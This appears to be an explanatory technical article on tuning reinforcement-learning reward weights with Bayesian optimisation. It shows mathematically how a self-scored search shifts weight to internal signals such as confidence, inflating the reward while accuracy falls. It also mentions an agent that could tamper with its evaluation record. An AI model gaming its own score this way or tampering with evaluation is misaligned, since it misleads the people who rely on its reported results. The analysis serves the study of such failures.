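# Tuning reward weights by Bayesian optimisation, and how the tuned weights can trade accuracy for internal metrics

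## What is a multi-part reward, and how does Bayesian optimisation set its weights?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward next time. One measure of success is seldom enough, so designers often add several together. A language model, for example, might earn points for a correct answer, the right format and brevity. Each part has a numerical weight that sets how much it counts towards the total. Engineers can choose the weights by hand or use an automatic search. A popular method for this search is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose which weights to try next.

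A reward can combine parts that measure success in the world, such as whether the answer was right, with parts that measure only the system's own state, such as how confident it was. Automatic tuning could move weight from correctness to confidence, so that confidence rises while accuracy falls. Whether that happens depends on two separate choices about what goes into the reward and what the search maximises.

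### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions: for each situation, it assigns a probability to every possible action. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. One complete attempt at a task is an episode. If the system earns reward r_t at step t, its return over the episode is

G = Σ_t γ^t · r_t

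where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. (Language-model training often sets γ to 1, since the episodes are short.) Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π), the average of G over many episodes.

When the reward has k parts, the usual recipe is a weighted sum:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wk·rk

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe this as common practice for language models trained on several goals at once. In one of their experiments, a model learns to call software tools, and its reward has two parts. The format part is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness part is between −3 and 3, depending on how well the names and parameters in the model's calls match those in the correct calls.

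The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return splits up in the same way: J(π) = w1·J1(π) + … + wk·Jk(π). A policy's score therefore depends only on its k expected returns, one for each part, and the weights determine which combination of returns scores highest. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that standard algorithms need the weights before training starts. The designer has to decide how much correctness a unit of brevity is worth before seeing any policy that trades one for the other.

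### External and internal signals

An external signal is a reward part that depends on a check against something outside the system. The simplest check is whether the response matches a known answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines this reward as 1 if the response is equivalent to the true answer and 0 otherwise. A program can be checked by running it against test cases. The correctness part in the tool-calling experiment is also an external signal, because it depends on a comparison with the true calls.

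An internal signal is a reward part that a computer can work out from the system's own state or outputs, with no answer key. Common ones are:

- Confidence. At each token the model has a probability distribution p_t over what comes next, and the entropy H(p_t) = −Σ p_t·log p_t measures how spread out it is. One reward of this type is the negative average entropy over the T tokens of a response, −(1/T)·Σ_t H(p_t). It approaches zero as the model approaches certainty.
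- Self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it agrees with the most common one and 0 if it does not. Suppose 10 of 16 answers are "42". Those ten earn the reward, whatever the true answer is.
- Novelty and learning progress. An agent predicts what its sensors will register next and earns reward as its predictions improve, an arrangement that *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* lists among the knowledge-based kinds of motivation.

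A model's entropy is attractive as a reward because it can be computed without answer keys, which are expensive, or good test suites, which are rare. But rewarding confidence or agreement assumes that they go together with correctness, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) spells out. The formulas don't enforce this, so a confident wrong answer earns as much as a confident right one.

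Format checks and length penalties are hard to classify. A person wrote the rule, but applying it requires only the output, so they are closer to internal metrics.

### Only the ratios of the weights matter

Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the order of the policies and the best policy stay the same. For example, weights of 2 and 6 have the same best policy as 1 and 3, or 0.25 and 0.75. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a proof for the general case of a reward scaled by a positive constant.

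We can therefore divide the weights by their total so that they sum to 1, provided none is negative and at least one is positive. A penalty can still be included as a part with negative values and a positive weight. This is the standard convention, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it in this form. It also reduces the search over k weights from k dimensions to k−1.

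In real training runs, the overall scale of the reward weights can matter as well as their ratio. Language-model training often subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. Doubling all the reward weights then has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the best policy stays the same only if the reward and β scale together, so β is effectively another weight and belongs in the ratio. Something similar holds for soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) notes that this algorithm is particularly sensitive to reward scale, which changes how much the agent explores, and tunes the scale as a separate parameter in two of its four test environments.

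The parts' relative influence can also differ from the ratio of their weights. In the tool-calling reward, correctness spans six units and format spans one, so equal weights do not mean equal influence. Many algorithms add the parts up and then standardise the total. *Two is better than one* (2026) shows that the part with more variance then dominates, and the other loses weight by the ratio of their standard deviations. If one part has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 0.05, nominal weights of 1 and 1 act like 10 and 1. Standardising each part before applying the weights removes this distortion, but Liu and colleagues found that a model may still concentrate on whichever goal is easiest, whatever the weights are.

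### Inner training and the outer search

Tuning the weights automatically takes two loops, one inside the other. Inner training is ordinary reinforcement learning with the weights held fixed, and it ends with a policy. The outer search proposes a set of weights, waits for inner training to finish, gives the resulting policy a score, and proposes new weights in light of it. If π(w) is the policy that training produces under weights w, and S is the outer score, the outer search is looking for

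w* = argmax_w S(π(w))

S does not have to be the reward. Dierkes and colleagues keep the two strictly apart. In their lunar-landing simulation the reward includes weighted terms for the craft's tilt, distance and velocity, because a learner needs frequent hints, while the outer score concerns how quickly the craft lands. That score plays no part in inner training. They also tried two outer scores on the same reward parts: the average task result, and the average minus its standard deviation. The second favours policies that perform evenly from one episode to the next, and it did produce policies with much less variation, at similar or better average performance. (Their search method was DEHB, which combines evolutionary search with early stopping of poor candidates. It is a relative of Bayesian optimisation in purpose, though not in mechanism.)

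Engineers therefore have a fairly free choice of outer score. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) notes that the score need not be differentiable in the reward parameters, so they can use plain accuracy on validation data. They could also use the weighted reward that the search is adjusting, which would make it a self-scored search. The choice between these two scores strongly affects which weights the search finds.

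### Bayesian optimisation step by step

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives the standard account. Let f(w) be the outer score that a policy would earn after training with weights w. This function has no known formula, so the only way to find its value at some w is to train a policy with those weights and measure its score.

The search begins with a few trials spread over the space of possible weights, because there are no earlier results to guide it. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, ran 25 trials to tune a language-model reward whose weights summed to 1. They took the weights for the first five trials from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly. Each trial was a short training run on 80 samples, and the outer score was the average reward on validation data.

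Next the search fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of f, to the results so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every w it supplies a normal distribution over the possible values of f(w), with a mean μ(w), the best estimate of the score, and a variance σ²(w), which says how uncertain the estimate is. It rests on a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the scores at two points should correlate; points close together get a high correlation. With a single noise-free trial the arithmetic is short. Let μ0 and σ0 be the mean and standard deviation before any data, y the observed score, and ρ the kernel's correlation between w and the tested point. Then

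μ(w) = μ0 + ρ·(y − μ0) and σ²(w) = σ0²·(1 − ρ²)

If μ0 = 0.50, σ0 = 0.20 and the observed score is 0.70, the estimate at a nearby point with ρ = 0.8 rises to 0.66 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.12. At a distant point with ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.52 and the standard deviation is still almost 0.20. With more trials the formulas use matrices, but uncertainty still vanishes at the tested points and grows with distance from them.

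The search then needs a rule for where to look next, an acquisition function. The most common one is expected improvement. Let f* be the best score so far. A new trial at w improves on it by f(w) − f* if that is positive, and by nothing otherwise, so the expected improvement is

EI(w) = E[max(f(w) − f*, 0)]

Since f(w) has a normal distribution under the surrogate, this has a closed form. With Δ = μ(w) − f* and σ = σ(w),

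EI(w) = Δ·Φ(Δ/σ) + σ·φ(Δ/σ)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Expected improvement goes up with the estimate and also with the uncertainty. Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. One candidate has an estimate of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and its expected improvement is about 0.020. Another has an estimate of only 0.68 but a standard deviation of 0.10, and it comes out ahead at about 0.031. The search tries the second, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better.

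Finding the w with the highest expected improvement is easy because the formula is quick to compute and has derivatives. The search then runs inner training with those weights, adds the new score to the data, and updates the surrogate. It repeats this cycle for a number of trials set in advance, then returns either the weights with the best observed score or those with the highest estimated mean. The best trial may not be the last. In one of the runs that Koo and colleagues plot, the highest validation reward came at trial 17.

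In reinforcement learning, two runs with the same weights but different random seeds can get very different scores. The method above assumes they get the same score, so f* may come from a lucky seed. Koo and colleagues used a noisy variant of expected improvement for this reason. Another remedy is to average several seeds per candidate, which increases the training compute proportionately. Dierkes and colleagues used three seeds.

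### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

Some Bayesian searches use a tree-structured Parzen estimator instead of a Gaussian process. Optuna and Hyperopt, two widely used tuning libraries, both offer it, and *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) analyses each of its components. The method models the weights given the score, whereas a Gaussian process models the score given the weights. It sorts past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates a probability density over the weights in each, l(w) for the better group and g(w) for the worse. It then draws candidates from l and picks the one with the largest ratio l(w)/g(w). One common rule puts the top 15 per cent of trials into the better group, and another takes a share of 0.25/√N, which after 100 trials means only three. Watanabe notes that the ratio ranks candidates by their probability of improvement, regardless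 of the size of the improvement, so the method tends to search close to weights that have already worked. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review, adds that Gaussian processes do better when parameters interact strongly, because the Parzen estimator does not model interactions. Reward weights always interact, because their effect depends on their ratio, so a good value for one depends on all the others. Optuna has a multivariate setting that estimates the densities jointly.

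### Why this kind of search suits reward weights

Weight tuning closely fits Frazier's list of problems that suit Bayesian optimisation. These problems have few inputs (at most about 20), a simple permitted region and no available gradient, and each evaluation takes substantial resources. Frazier gives the set of inputs that sum to 1 as a typical region.

The main reason to avoid exhaustive search is that each candidate set of weights requires a training run, so the number of runs quickly becomes impractical. To map how one reward weight interacts with one training setting in the lunar-landing task, Dierkes and colleagues tried 100 values of each with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs. That is feasible in a small simulation. For their task in which a robot arm wipes a table, which has seven reward weights, even a more efficient search took about 120 hours.

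The other reason to use Bayesian optimisation is that it does not need a gradient. The outer score depends on the weights only through a whole training run, and differentiating through thousands of random samples and updates is seldom practical. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the training module as a black box that takes five reward weights and returns measures of video quality and stalling.

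A Gaussian process normally assumes that f is continuous, but a small change in the weights can make training produce a quite different policy, which can make f jump. The surrogate will smooth over such a jump.

### One search by engineers, or many by the system itself

In all these cases engineers run the search once, before deployment. They choose the outer score, look at the winning policy and decide whether to use it. A self-tuning system instead repeats the search on itself while it operates, so its reward weights keep changing and each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) is fairly close to this. It uses language-model agents to retune a recommender's reward settings, but they do so by reasoning about the settings rather than by Bayesian optimisation.

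Repetition changes the problem in two ways. First, people may no longer inspect each round's result before it takes effect. Second, the surrogate is fitted to all past trials as if they measured one fixed function f, but in a self-tuning system the same weights can produce different scores in different months because training starts from a different policy each time.

### An agent with three policies

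A small invented example makes it possible to follow the effects of the weights by hand. A question-answering agent samples several answers to each question and submits the most common one. Its accuracy is the share of questions on which the submitted answer is right, an external signal. Its self-consistency is the average share of samples that agree with the submitted answer, an internal signal. Each question is an episode of one step, so return and reward are the same thing. With weight w on accuracy and 1−w on self-consistency, a policy's expected reward is

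r = w·accuracy + (1−w)·self-consistency

Inner training can reach three policies. Policy A is usually right, but its samples often disagree. Policy B is somewhat less accurate than A, but its samples agree more often. Policy C gives nearly the same answer every time and is usually wrong.

| Policy | Accuracy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.98 |

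## Which systems tune their reward weights automatically, and what do they score them against?

A search that scores the three example policies by accuracy will look for weights that produce policy A, however much that reduces self-consistency. Most published systems that tune reward weights likewise use a plain measure of success as their outer score, such as games won or distance walked, and its meaning stays the same whatever weights the search tries. A few use a learned reward model or a set of business metrics instead. None of the systems described here openly runs a self-scored search in which new weights alone could raise the score, although one comes close in form.

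These systems provide only indirect evidence about the conflict between accuracy and confidence, because none of them rewards a model for being confident or self-consistent. Their reward terms mostly measure things such as a robot's speed or the number of infected computers.

### Early searches scored by task success

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, tuned the reward of a mobile robot that has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. They used an evolutionary search to look first for the reward that led to the most completed tasks and then, with that reward fixed, for the neural network architecture that earned the most reward. Only the first stage used task completion as its score, so the second depended on the first having found a good reward.

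In the same year, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Wins come only at the end of a match, too rarely to learn from easily, so each agent also earned points for events such as picking up a flag, using its own weights for these events. Population-based training runs many agents side by side and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In this case, the strong agents were those that won matches. The events happen in the game, so they are external signals in the sense used here, though the paper calls the points "internal rewards" because each agent has its own scheme.

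According to Dierkes and colleagues, the Quake III work gave the first evidence that tuning rewards and training settings together can beat tuning only the settings with a hand-made reward. It tested a custom-built method on one game, so it did not show whether the benefit was general.

### Reward weights depend on the training settings

Dierkes and colleagues tuned reward weights together with hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) in four simulated tasks. They scored the results by landing time for a lander, distance for two walking robots, and dirt removed for a table-wiping arm. Each task's reward had three to seven adjustable weights. In the landing and wiping tasks, the reward at the end of an episode was fixed, so the search could change only the rewards that guide the agent towards it.

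Each search had a compute budget equal to 80 full training runs with soft actor-critic, or 133 with proximal policy optimisation, another common training algorithm. The budget was the same whether the search tuned the weights, the hyperparameters or both. These are the median results with soft actor-critic:

| Task | Default values | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
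| Lander, time (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Humanoid robot, distance | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Table wiping, dirt removed (maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

For the lander, tuning the reward weights alone did about as well as tuning the weights and hyperparameters together. In table wiping, nearly all the gain came from the hyperparameters, and the humanoid robot needed both. Dierkes and colleagues found no pattern for predicting which of the two to tune, which is one reason to tune them together.

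Their main reason is that the best reward weights depend on the hyperparameters, and vice versa. In their map of the lander task, the best weight for distance from the landing pad changed a great deal as the hyperparameters changed. The best weight for velocity changed less, and the best weight for tilt stayed near zero. Some weights gave poor results at every hyperparameter value they tried. An engineer who later changes a hyperparameter such as the learning rate may therefore have to tune the weights again.

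### Following the gradient of task success

Bayesian optimisation treats inner training as a black box. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes MORSE, a method that uses information from inside that training. A person supplies a success test for the whole episode and several simpler rewards that give feedback at every step. An outer search then adjusts the weights on those rewards to raise the success rate.

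It does so by estimating a gradient. Let J be task success, θ the parameters of the policy and φ the parameters that determine the weights. Since the weights affect success only through the policy,

dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ) · (dθ/dφ)

The first factor is the usual gradient for improving a policy. The second is how the trained policy would shift if the weights changed slightly. Computing it directly would mean differentiating through the entire training run. MORSE avoids this by assuming that inner training has converged, so that the gradient of the weighted reward with respect to θ is zero, and deriving the second factor from that condition. The calculation still requires the inverse of a very large matrix, which Xie and colleagues approximate with a series. If training stops too early, the assumption fails and the gradient is distorted, so they advise waiting for convergence before each update.

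A gradient search can get stuck at weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. When progress stalls, MORSE may jump to weights unlike those it has already tried. The probability of a jump is one minus the policy's success rate, so it is 0.7 for a policy that succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

In eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine reward parts, MORSE reached success rates comparable to those of expert-tuned weights. The gradient alone did worse, and it fell further behind when Xie and colleagues widened the permitted range of each weight from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. A negative weight can turn a penalty into a bonus, and only the outer score keeps the search from doing this.

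The comparison with experts has a weakness, because the test of success relied on some of the expert knowledge that the search was meant to replace. An episode counted as a success only if quantities such as torque stayed below set limits, and Xie and colleagues chose those limits by training a policy with the expert weights and measuring its largest values. In a new task, somebody would have to choose the limits another way.

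### Letting a language model write the reward parts

The systems so far start from a fixed list of reward parts. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have a language model write the parts and leave the weights to Bayesian optimisation. The model first writes several candidate reward functions for a task. Each part then gets an uncertainty score U between 0 and 1, which is low if most candidates contain something similar and high if few do. After removing redundant candidates, the system tunes the weights of the rest with a Gaussian process and a modified form of expected improvement:

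uEI(w) = EI(w) · exp(−Σ_j U_j · (w_j − w_j*)²)

Here w* is the best set of weights found so far. If a proposed trial changes one weight by 1 and leaves the others alone, its expected improvement shrinks by about 10 per cent for a part with U = 0.1 and by about 59 per cent for a part with U = 0.9. The search therefore tries a wide range of weights for familiar parts and stays close to the best known value for unusual ones.

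The uncertainty score is a kind of self-consistency measure, because it depends on how often the model repeats itself. But it only affects which weights the search tries. Each set of weights still goes through a simulated training run, and the outer score is the benchmark's own measure of task success.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 35 simulated robot tasks. On the 20 that require two robot hands, its rewards gave an average success rate of 0.675, compared with 0.459 for rewards written by human researchers. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the numbers, reached 0.466. The new system also needed fewer training runs to find its best reward, about 58 per task compared with Eureka's 80.

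Much of this advantage seems to come from not having the language model choose the numbers. When Yang and colleagues had the model set the weights as well, results were worse for the same number of training runs. They also found that Eureka's rewards deteriorated during the search in 23 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark. In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the numbers, and in one task it kept cycling through the same few values.

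In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent run the entire search. They argue that a surrogate model for whole reward programs would need too many training runs before it became useful. Their agent reads the full record of past trials, records suspected causes of failure, and writes the next batch of rewards. On ten two-handed manipulation tasks, its average success rate was 29.9 per cent above the mean of five other language-model searches with the same number of trials.

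Li and colleagues again use the task's own metric as the outer score. An agent that can edit files might tamper with its data, which a Gaussian process cannot do. They therefore run the evaluation outside the agent's environment, give the agent no tool that can start it, and let only the evaluator add to the record of scores.

### What the botnet-defence search scored

Kamilin, Yamaguchi and Yoshioka (2026) use off-the-shelf Bayesian optimisation to set reward weights in *Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Botnet Defense System in Grid Topology Networks*. Their agent defends a simulated grid of devices against a botnet, a network of infected machines. At each step it can release a "white-hat worm", a program that spreads like malware but removes the infection and later deletes itself. The agent wins if it removes or contains the botnet and loses if the infection reaches the edge of the grid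 or time runs out.

The reward has six adjustable coefficients. Three apply at the end of the episode and set the reward for winning, the penalty for losing and the bonus for winning quickly. The other three apply at each step and set the rewards for reducing the number of infected devices and for blocking the infection's path to the edge, and the penalty for spreading more worms. Kamilin and colleagues first chose values by hand, then ran 30 trials with Optuna's tree-structured Parzen estimator. In each trial, the agent trained for 250 episodes and then played 50 evaluation episodes.

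The description of the method does not state what Optuna maximised over those 50 episodes. The two obvious candidates are the share of episodes won and the total reward. Maximising total reward would have made the search self-scored. It would also have been a poor objective, because Optuna could set the winning reward anywhere from 0.1 to 2 and so could have raised the total by choosing 2, without winning any more episodes.

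When discussing their results later in the paper, Kamilin and colleagues explain that they used Optuna to raise the winning rate, not win efficiency, which is the winning rate multiplied by (10 − steps to win)/9. The outer score was therefore most likely the share of evaluation episodes won, which does not depend on the coefficients.

Tuning improved the winning rate very little. Averaged over training, the rate was 0.9616 with the hand-set coefficients and 0.9655 with the tuned ones. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.004, that difference could easily be chance. Win efficiency fell from 0.833 to 0.823, about one standard deviation. Kamilin and colleagues attribute the fall to the outer score, which counted wins, so the search could accept slower ones. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is too small to confirm it. Most of the system's gain over its predecessor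 came from a rule that limits the agent to useful actions. That rule alone raised the winning rate from 0.6581 to 0.9652.

### A learned reward model as the outer score

Language-model training often has no simple measure of success. Koo and colleagues wanted their models to give helpful answers, so they used a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences that assigns each answer a single score R. Ordinary training gives R as a reward once, at the last token. Their method spreads it over the answer, giving the most reward to the tokens that contributed most to the score.

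SHAP and LIME, two general methods for explaining a model's output, estimate a token's contribution by hiding some of the tokens and observing how the score changes. A third method uses the reward model's attention, its internal weighting of the tokens. The outer search sets how much weight each estimate gets and how much of the reward to leave at the end, using average validation reward as its score.

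This is the system that looks most like a self-scored search. Koo and colleagues at one point describe the outer score as the reward under a given set of weights, which suggests that the weights enter into the score. In their setup, though, the total cannot change. Suppose that SHAP assigns the tokens shares s_1 to s_T, which sum to 1. If a fraction w1 of the reward follows these shares and the remaining fraction w2 stays at the end, the answer earns

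w1·R·(s_1 + … + s_T) + w2·R = (w1 + w2)·R = R

because the weights also sum to 1. The search can move credit from one token to another, but it can only raise its score by producing a policy whose answers the reward model prefers. A reward that adds accuracy to confidence has no such protection, because the two parts are different quantities and shifting weight between them changes the total.

A reward model can still be wrong about which answers are good, so Koo and colleagues added two outside checks. AlpacaEval uses another language model to compare each answer with one from the model before reinforcement learning, and reports how often the new answer wins. MT-Bench has a language model grade answers to a fixed set of questions. Neither check played any part in the outer search. Their results on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, include these:

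| Training reward | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward at the last token | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Tuned mix with SHAP and LIME | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| Tuned mix with SHAP and attention | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |

The mix of SHAP and LIME beat ordinary training on all three measures. The mix of SHAP and attention also raised the reward-model score and MT-Bench, but its win rate fell by more than six percentage points, to just above 50%. Judged by the outer score alone, the two mixes were almost equal. This is only one comparison, and MT-Bench and the win rate disagree, so it is weak evidence that the search damaged the model. It still illustrates why a learned score needs a held-out external test.

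### Recommenders that retune themselves in live use

Two systems adjust their weights while real people use them. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes one at YouTube, where agents based on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the system that ranks videos. A first agent can compare changes to the network or the training algorithm by their training loss, a measure of prediction error, but this does not work for changes to the reward. A model that only predicts clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier, so choosing by loss would favour the simpler reward whether or not it was better for viewers.

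The YouTube team therefore tuned four numerical settings of the reward on live traffic, without an offline metric. A second agent chose settings, tested them and compared the outcomes, and after two weeks it had found a combination that beat the existing one. A company-wide metric rose by 0.05 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.08), and a metric for the part of the site in question rose by 0.21 per cent (0.13 to 0.29). Engineers had spent several months trying and failing to improve both metrics at once.

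The system's outer score is a list of business metrics ranked by importance, plus guardrails that limit how far certain other metrics may move. Controlled experiments on real viewers provide an outside measurement of all these metrics, and engineers review the results at the end. The engineers acknowledge, however, that no metric captures user satisfaction directly.

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Sortify, the shopping company Shopee's system for tuning seven parameters of the formula that orders products on a page. The formula balances relevance, advertising bids and price. It is not a reinforcement-learning reward, but tuning it poses the same problem of weighing one goal against another.

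About every four hours, Optuna runs 5,000 trials with a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It can run this many because each trial only scores logged data and does not train a policy. The offline score uses influence share, which measures how much each factor determines the order of the products. A typical goal is to maximise the influence of sales value, with a penalty if the influence of the number of orders falls by more than 5 per cent. Influence share resembles an internal signal in that it describes the formula's own behaviour and contains no information about what shoppers go on to buy.

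In live experiments, sales improved by much less than the offline score suggested. Over seven rounds in one country, the offline gain in the influence of sales value rose from 18.2 to 41.6 per cent, while the change in actual sales value, measured against a control group, went from −3.6 to +9.2 per cent. The size of the error differed between business metrics.

Sortify uses these live results to correct its next search. A simple linear model predicts online gains from offline gains, and the system refits it after every round. A language model then reviews up to 20 past rounds. It can make limited changes, such as shifting the linear model's constant by at most 0.1 or multiplying a penalty by a factor of 0.5 to 2, but it does not set the seven parameters itself.

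In a second country, after 23 rounds, the new parameters raised sales value per user by 4.15 per cent and advertising revenue by 3.58 per cent in a seven-day experiment. Shopee then adopted them for all users there. People choose the goals and limits once for each market, but nobody has to approve each round, so the live experiments are the main safeguard. Each round's experiment lasts only about three and a half hours, and Cheng and colleagues list statistical uncertainty when traffic is low as one of the system's limitations.

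### Changing the weights during a single training run

Some methods use less compute by changing the weights during a single run instead of training afresh for each set. DynaOpt, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to write counselling responses that are fluent, coherent and good reflections of what the client said. It adjusts the three weights with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of a few options and learns from the result. DRBO (dynamic reward balancing optimisation) instead measures the model on each metric and gives more weight to the weakest. Both methods adjust the weights using the same quality scores that make up the reward, so an error in one of those scores affects the weights as well as the policy. It is also hard to tell whether a score improved because of the new weights or because of the additional training.

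### The systems by outer score

Among all these systems, only those of Koo, Kamilin and Yang and their colleagues apply Bayesian optimisation to the weights of a reinforcement-learning reward.

| Outer score | System | What the search sets | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric: completed navigation tasks | AutoRL, Chiang and colleagues | Reward parameters | Evolutionary search |
| Task metric: matches won | Quake III agents, Jaderberg and colleagues | Weights of game events, hyperparameters | Population-based training |
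| Task metric: time, distance or dirt removed | Dierkes and colleagues | Reward weights, hyperparameters | Evolutionary search with early stopping |
| Task metric: success rate | MORSE, Xie and colleagues | Reward weights | Gradient with occasional jumps |
| Task metric: benchmark's measure of success | Yang and colleagues | Reward parts and weights | Language model for parts, Bayesian optimisation for weights |
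| Task metric: benchmark's measure of success | Li and colleagues | Whole reward program | Language-model agent |
| Task metric: winning rate (most likely) | Kamilin and colleagues | Six reward coefficients | Bayesian optimisation (Parzen estimator) |
| Learned reward model | Koo and colleagues | Division of the reward among tokens | Bayesian optimisation (Gaussian process) |
| Several metrics: live business results with guardrails | *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* | Four reward settings | Language-model agent |
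| Several metrics: offline influence with penalties, corrected by live results | Sortify, Cheng and colleagues | Seven ranking parameters | Parzen estimator with language-model controller |
| Several metrics: the quality scores in the reward | DynaOpt | Three reward weights | Bandit |
| Several metrics: the quality scores in the reward | DRBO | Reward weights | Fixed rule |
| The weighted reward itself | None in which new weights alone could raise the score | – | – |

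## Why would the search favour internal signals when nobody asked it to?

A search over reward weights optimises only the outer score, so it will move weight to internal signals whenever that is the easier way to raise the score, even if the designers wanted accuracy. The clearest case is the self-scored search, but none of the published systems above openly runs one, so the argument relies on mathematics and related systems, not direct experiments.

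### Why a self-scored search puts all the weight on one part

Suppose inner training always finds the best policy for the weights it receives. With J_i(π) as the expected return of policy π on part i, the score that a self-scored search records at weights w is

J*(w) = max_π [w1·J1(π) + … + wk·Jk(π)]

For any one policy, the sum in brackets is a linear function of the weights. J* follows whichever policy's line is highest at each point, which makes it convex. To see why, take two sets of weights u and v and a mixture of them, m = t·u + (1−t)·v. The best policy for m earns t times its score under u plus (1−t) times its score under v. Neither of those can exceed the best score available under u or v, so

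J*(m) ≤ t·J*(u) + (1−t)·J*(v)

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this surface as piecewise linear and convex.

Any set of weights that sums to 1 is a mixture of the corners, where one part has weight 1 and the others have 0. Let M_i be the highest return that any policy can earn on part i alone. Applying the inequality to the corners gives

J*(w) ≤ w1·M1 + … + wk·Mk

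The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest M_i. The search can reach that maximum by giving all the weight to the part with the highest achievable return.

In the example with three policies, where w is the weight on accuracy, the search would record these scores:

| Weight on accuracy | Policy after training | Recorded score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.800 | 0.80 |
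| 0.75 | A | 0.750 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.775 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | C | 0.835 | 0.40 |
| 0 | C | 0.980 | 0.40 |

The best recorded score is 0.98, at w = 0. A dashboard with only this score would show an improvement from 0.80 to 0.98, even though accuracy had halved.

Between w = 0.5 and w = 0, the score rises by 0.205. Of that, 0.075 requires no change in behaviour, because policy B, without retraining, scores 0.85 when only self-consistency counts. The other 0.13 comes from inner training, which replaces B with C.

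A search that took small uphill steps from w = 0.9 would stop at w = 1 and keep policy A. Bayesian optimisation searches more thoroughly, spreading its first trials across the whole range. It finds the worse agent here because any trial with a weight below 0.30 on accuracy scores above 0.80.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves the same convexity, but its method looks for the weights that minimise J*, in order to help whichever goal is doing worst. In the example, the minimum is at w ≈ 0.71, where A and B tie at 0.74. The resulting policy is balanced, since an agent that used A on 43 per cent of questions and B on the rest would get 0.74 on both accuracy and self-consistency. Maximising J* over the weights leads instead to the most lopsided policy.

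### What this result depends on

The proof applies equally to internal and external signals. The search favours whichever signal can reach the highest value. When both run from 0 to 1, that is often the internal one, because a policy can score 1 on it without solving the task. For example, an agent that always gives the same answer is perfectly self-consistent, but its accuracy depends on how hard the questions are.

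Changing the units can reverse the outcome. If the designers scored accuracy from 0 to 2, policy A would earn 1.60 at w = 1, and the search would put all the weight on accuracy. It would also favour accuracy over negative entropy, the confidence reward defined earlier, because negative entropy can never exceed zero. The search could favour negative entropy only if somebody rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which is natural when combining signals. A penalty for unsafe behaviour is also worth zero at best, so a self-scored search would remove it whenever any other part had a positive return.

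The result also assumes that inner training reaches the best policy. Real training often falls short, and then the recorded score can lie below J* and need not be convex, so the highest point might not be at a corner. Even then, any trained policy's score rises if weight moves towards the part on which it already does best.

Finally, the search favours internal signals only if the outer score uses the weights being tuned. If the outer score were accuracy alone, every w above 0.71 would produce policy A and tie for the best score. Self-consistency could stay in the reward as a training aid, but giving it more weight would not raise the outer score.

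### Bounds and penalty terms

Designers can limit each weight to a permitted range. The score remains convex, so it is now highest at a corner of the permitted region, and the search tends to push weights to their limits. In the example, a floor of 0.5 on the accuracy weight works well because the score is 0.775 at the floor and 0.80 at w = 1, so the search selects w = 1. A floor of 0.2 fails because the score there is 0.864, so the search selects the floor, where the policy is C. The result changes at a floor of one third, a value the designers could not know without first training all three policies.

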